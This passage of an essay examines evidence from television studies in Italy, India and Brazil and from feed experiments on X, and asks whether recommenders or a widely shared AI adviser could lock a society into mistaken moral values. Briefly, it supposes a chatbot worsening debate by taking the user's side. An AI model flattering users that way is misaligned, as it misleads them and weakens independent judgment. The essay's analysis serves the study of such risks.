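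Italian television provides some evidence that media influence can last this long. Silvio Berlusconi's private network, Mediaset, reached different parts of Italy at different times in the early 1980s and showed only entertainment. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that people with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first ran in 1994, and the difference persisted for five elections. It came from the very young and the elderly, who watched the most. People who had watched as children were also less civic-minded as adults. Voting does not directly measure moral values, but the study covers a much longer period than any feed experiment.

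Other evidence suggests that part of the influence fades when people leave the platform. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Switching off the algorithm does not have this effect, and they think the reason may be that deactivation also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. If so, part of the change depends on surroundings that the algorithm helped to build, and people can recover by leaving them. They can't easily leave if everyone they know shares those surroundings.

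The second premise is therefore plausible but unproven for recommenders. The small size of seven-week effects is not enough reason to reject it, but long-term effects cannot be estimated by multiplying those effects by the number of years people have used a feed.

### From opinions to moral values

The third premise has less support. On X, opinions about current events shifted but party loyalty did not. The University of St.Gallen suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted. That may be true, but the result is equally consistent with feeds having no effect on those identities.

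*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007), a study of cable television in rural India, comes closer to morals. It examined what happened to women's attitudes when cable arrived in a village. Interviewers visited 2,700 households in 180 villages in three successive years, and 21 of the villages got cable for the first time in the second or third year. The researchers could therefore compare changes in women's answers in those villages with changes elsewhere over the same period.

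After cable arrived, women were less likely to say it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife and less likely to prefer a son. They also reported more say in decisions about their own lives. Some of the effects were as large as the difference associated with about five years of education. Views on wife-beating are moral views, so the study seems to show that a new medium changed a community's morals within a year or so.

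A later reanalysis weakens that conclusion. *All You Need is Cable TV?* (Iversen and Palmer-Jones, 2018) reproduced most of the original results but found no effect on women without any education, who made up 54 percent of the women in the survey. It also analyzed separately the six situations in which interviewers had asked about beating, and found that cable had no effect on answers about three of them.

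The item that changed most was about a wife who took household money and misused it. The original article had wrongly described it as being about a wife whose family failed to provide expected gifts such as jewellery. Without this item, the effect on tolerance of beating was smaller and only marginally significant. Cable also had no effect on the share of women who rejected beating in every situation, which some researchers consider the better measure.

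Iversen and Palmer-Jones add that the survey had little statistical power, so even its significant results may be false positives. Another possibility is that women learned from television which answers an educated interviewer would expect. The study is a useful example of how to look for moral change, but it is weak evidence that the change happened, and it did not involve a recommender.

### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

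Brazil offers stronger evidence that a medium can shift a norm on a national scale. The average number of children per woman there fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. The government had no policy of reducing births, and for a time even advertising contraceptives was illegal. Over the same years, the share of households with a television rose from 8 to 81 percent.

Most Brazilians watched the evening soap operas, or *novelas*, of a single network, Rede Globo. The families in them were much smaller than real ones. In 115 novelas that Globo showed between 1965 and 1999, 72 percent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21 percent had one. Several of the writers opposed the military government and used their plots to spread new ideas, including female independence and criticism of religious and traditional values.

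Two trends that happen together prove little, because schooling, cities and access to contraception were changing too. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, took advantage of the fact that Globo's signal reached different areas in different years. With invented numbers, suppose that yearly births per 100 women fall from 12 to 9 in an area that has just received Globo, and from 13 to 10.5 in an area still waiting for it:

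effect = (9 − 12) − (10.5 − 13) = −0.5

Most of the fall happened in both areas, so Globo can't explain it. The remaining half a birth is Globo's estimated effect, assuming the two would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

Using census data on 3,475 areas, La Ferrara and colleagues found that women in areas with Globo were about 6 percent less likely than other women to give birth in any given year. The reduction was 11 percent among women aged 35 to 44 and not significant among women under 25, so women seem to have stopped having children sooner rather than started later. The effect was largest among poorer and less educated women. This differs from the Indian result, so education doesn't affect people's response to television in the same way everywhere.

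The main risk in this comparison is that Globo may have expanded first into places where families were already getting smaller. This is less likely because governments often granted television licences to political allies, and the researchers also tested for it. They found that births fell only after Globo arrived, and that neither its future arrival nor its presence in neighbouring areas predicted an area's current births.

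Several findings help separate the effect of the novelas on births from that of television in general. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name their children after the main characters of that year's novelas. A rival network that relied on imported programmes had no significant effect on births. Globo's effect was stronger among women close in age to the main female characters. None is conclusive alone, but together they make it hard to attribute the effect only to electricity, shopping or spending evenings indoors. The published article, *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), reaches the same main conclusions.

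A 6 percent reduction is small compared with a fall of half. But the estimate could be too low because, like the experiments on individual feeds, it leaves out any influence that reached the whole country. Comparing whole areas does at least capture the influence that neighbours pass on to one another.

Globo now covers about 98 percent of Brazil's municipalities, so researchers could no longer run this comparison on new data. They could measure the change only because the network took decades to spread. A chatbot, by contrast, can become available across a country in a day. Researchers could compare early users with late ones, but people choose when to start, and those who start early differ from the rest.

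Census records don't include attitudes, so the Brazilian study can't show whether women came to think differently about family life or just saw that another life was possible. There is also no reason to call the result a mistake, since many people would count both smaller families and less tolerance of wife-beating as progress. The television studies support the idea that one source can shift a norm for millions of people, but they don't show a society confirming an error. Globo showed everyone the same novelas, whereas a recommender or chatbot also learns from the people it has influenced.

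### Many platforms or one adviser

Recommenders currently seem ill suited to moving a whole society in one direction, because even a single platform shows people very different things. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts people saw from 5.4 to 9.3 percent for Democrats, and from 52.4 to 54.2 percent for Republicans and independents. The two groups' feeds remained far apart, and the algorithm also favoured activists from each group's own side.

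Different platforms may also push in different directions because their owners and users differ, but this doesn't guarantee variety. An earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners. Still, about half of American adults rarely or never get news from social media, so other sources matter a great deal.

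If recommenders mainly split people into groups, moral disagreement would survive, however unpleasant it became. According to Qiu and colleagues, systematic reviews have not settled whether recommenders create echo chambers.

The fourth premise is more plausible for chatbots because they pool what they learn from their users. Competition between chatbots would help if they learned from different people and gave different advice. It would help much less if companies trained their models on the same texts and adjusted them to please the same kinds of users.

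### What could correct a mistaken outlook

People learn morals from their families, religions and laws as well as from screens. They also see for themselves when someone gets hurt, and they argue about what is right. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* reports that popularity rankings tend to correct themselves. If moral debate does too, the fifth premise is false for many errors.

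These influences are less dependable than they look. Parents watch the same programmes and consult the same systems as everyone else, and legislators respond to voters. In Brazil, the novelas criticized traditional and religious values, among other things, and those values did not prevent the fall in family size. Laws and scriptures change more slowly than opinions, so they can preserve an older view for comparison, but judges and clergy still have to interpret them.

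People can also know about a harm at first hand and still accept a moral view that excuses it. Women in the Tamil Nadu villages did not need television to know what a beating was, yet in the 2001 Indian survey about 80 percent of them said it was acceptable for a husband to beat a wife who misused household money. Iversen and Palmer-Jones consider the question leading, so the true figure may be lower.

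Argument also works only if dissenters can reach others. In the lock-in model they can't, because everyone hears only from the adviser. Real societies are not like that yet, so the fifth premise looks doubtful today, but it would become more plausible if families, schools and courts all came to rely on the same adviser.

Together, the premises do not yet make this kind of drift likely. Some changes of opinion are real and could plausibly persist. But there is little evidence that recommender feeds change moral values, and current recommenders do not shift everyone in the same direction. The argument is stronger for a widely shared AI adviser, although the evidence about advisers is newer and depends more on models.

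### Three coherentist replies

If the premises held, people could not discover the error by checking whether their values fit together, which is the alternative coherent systems objection again. Studying their values closely would not necessarily show them what else they could have come to believe. Similarly, according to Salganik and colleagues, knowing more about the songs or the participants would not have removed the unpredictability in Music Lab. Coherentists have three main replies, and each depends on something a recommender or AI adviser can affect.

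One reply is that a justified set of beliefs must take in observations it does not control. BonJour required the believer to treat many spontaneous observations as reliable, which rules out a coherent story with no connection to the world. A recommender doesn't alter people's senses, but it selects much of what reaches them. The viewer whose feed filled up with burglaries may have seen only real ones and still have come to overestimate how common they are.

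Unselected observations can also lose their influence, as people's own measurements do in the lock-in model. It is harder still to say what counts as an observation in morals, but perhaps the closest equivalent is a strong reaction to a particular case, such as the sight of someone being humiliated. Chen and colleagues found that showing people other users' verdicts, without any arguments, could make them less sure of such judgments. So this reply holds only if people meet a fair range of cases and give their own reactions some weight.

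Another reply is that agreement between independent sources is good evidence, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose a moral question has a correct yes-or-no answer, both answers seem equally likely at first, and each of five advisers is right 60 percent of the time. If all five agree independently, the odds that they are right are:

(0.6 / 0.4)⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1

That is a probability of about 88 percent. If four of them copied the fifth, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent, even though a person who asks all five hears the same answers in both cases.

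Partial dependence does a surprising amount of damage. When people estimate a quantity such as the length of a field, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates is only as accurate as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors in people's estimates have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, averaging a million estimates is about as accurate as averaging ten independent ones. The figure doesn't carry over directly to moral judgments, which are not measurements, but it shows why near-universal agreement could be weak evidence in a society where everyone takes some advice from the same source.

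A shared adviser weakens this reply the most because, according to Qiu and colleagues, users and developers each mistake the other for an independent source. Recommenders weaken it less when they show people different material, but they also make it hard to see that people's choices depend on the same system. On X, for example, users who separately chose to follow the same activist may all have found that activist through the algorithm.

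The remaining reply is that a set of beliefs earns trust by staying coherent through a long period of criticism and new evidence. But beliefs can be stable because they survived good criticism or because good criticism rarely reached anyone, and an outside observer would see the same stability either way.

Feeds today contain plenty of criticism, but Twitter's engagement ranking favoured angry criticism. People who mostly see their opponents furious may become more confident in their own view without ever hearing the best argument against it. A chatbot could make this better by giving that argument calmly, or worse by taking the user's side. Recommenders don't refute this reply, but they make a view's long survival weaker evidence than it would be after a fair debate.

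### Possible external anchors

All three replies rely on something other than coherence, so we still have to find an external anchor. Suppose that over twenty years, support for jailing people who can't repay their debts rises from 20 to 60 percent in a country where most people consult the same AI system. In one region that never adopted the system, support rises from 20 to 45 percent. The table compares what we would learn from four possible anchors.

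| Anchor | Reading in this example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | Support has risen by 40 points | The earlier view was mistaken, or an older system had induced it |
| Unexposed groups | The system accounts for about 15 of the 40 points | Everyone has used the system, or the groups differ in other ways |
| Stated preferences | Most people approve, even on reflection | People's reflective judgments have shifted too |
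| Welfare measures | Debtors' children eat less and leave school earlier | People disagree about what welfare is or whose welfare counts |

Earlier preferences can reveal a gradual change that nobody noticed, but not whether the change was an error. Carroll and colleagues show that a system that simply enforces earlier preferences can lock in bad ones. Preference surveys would be more useful if they also recorded people's reasons. In the example, 80 percent once opposed jailing debtors. If many of them had said that prison makes repayment impossible, a later researcher could check whether anyone had answered that argument or people had just stopped making it.

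Unexposed groups are most useful for identifying what caused a change in values, but their own values have no special moral authority. In the Indian case, if the study's original findings are right, women in villages without cable remained more accepting of wife-beating. Using those villages as the moral standard would have meant classing an improvement as harmful drift. Similarly, the region without the AI system might have resisted a harsh new attitude to debtors, or it might only have been slower to accept a good argument for that attitude.

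Stated preferences are easy to collect and can give an early warning, as they did on Twitter, but they stop doing so once people come to want what they are getting. In the debt example, asking people for a considered opinion instead of a quick one would not help if the adviser had also supplied the reasons they weighed.

Welfare measures depend least on approval, especially when they record harms such as hunger, illness or early death. Reported happiness is less reliable because people can adapt to poor conditions, and it may also fail to detect a change in values. Turning on X's algorithm changed users' political opinions but had no measurable effect on their well-being.

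Even hunger statistics count against a policy only if someone judges that debtors' children matter and that their hunger outweighs whatever lenders gain. The first judgment is much less controversial than the policy, which is why the statistics are useful, but a society can stop making it. Qiu and colleagues give slavery as an example of a harmful belief that a population might converge on. A slaveholding society could report rising prosperity by leaving enslaved people out of its figures.

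Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems can make acceptable trade-offs without a complete theory, since people help one another without one. Anchors may work similarly. None of the four is reliable alone, but they fail under different conditions, so a disagreement among them is worth investigating. If most people approve of debtors' prisons while debtors' children go hungry, approval is no longer enough to settle whether the prisons are acceptable.

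If everyone used the same system, there would be no unexposed groups for comparison, and fully coherent drift would change stated preferences too. Of the four anchors, only earlier preferences and welfare measures would remain. Researchers could use earlier preferences only if someone had recorded people's values, and their reasons for them, before the change began.
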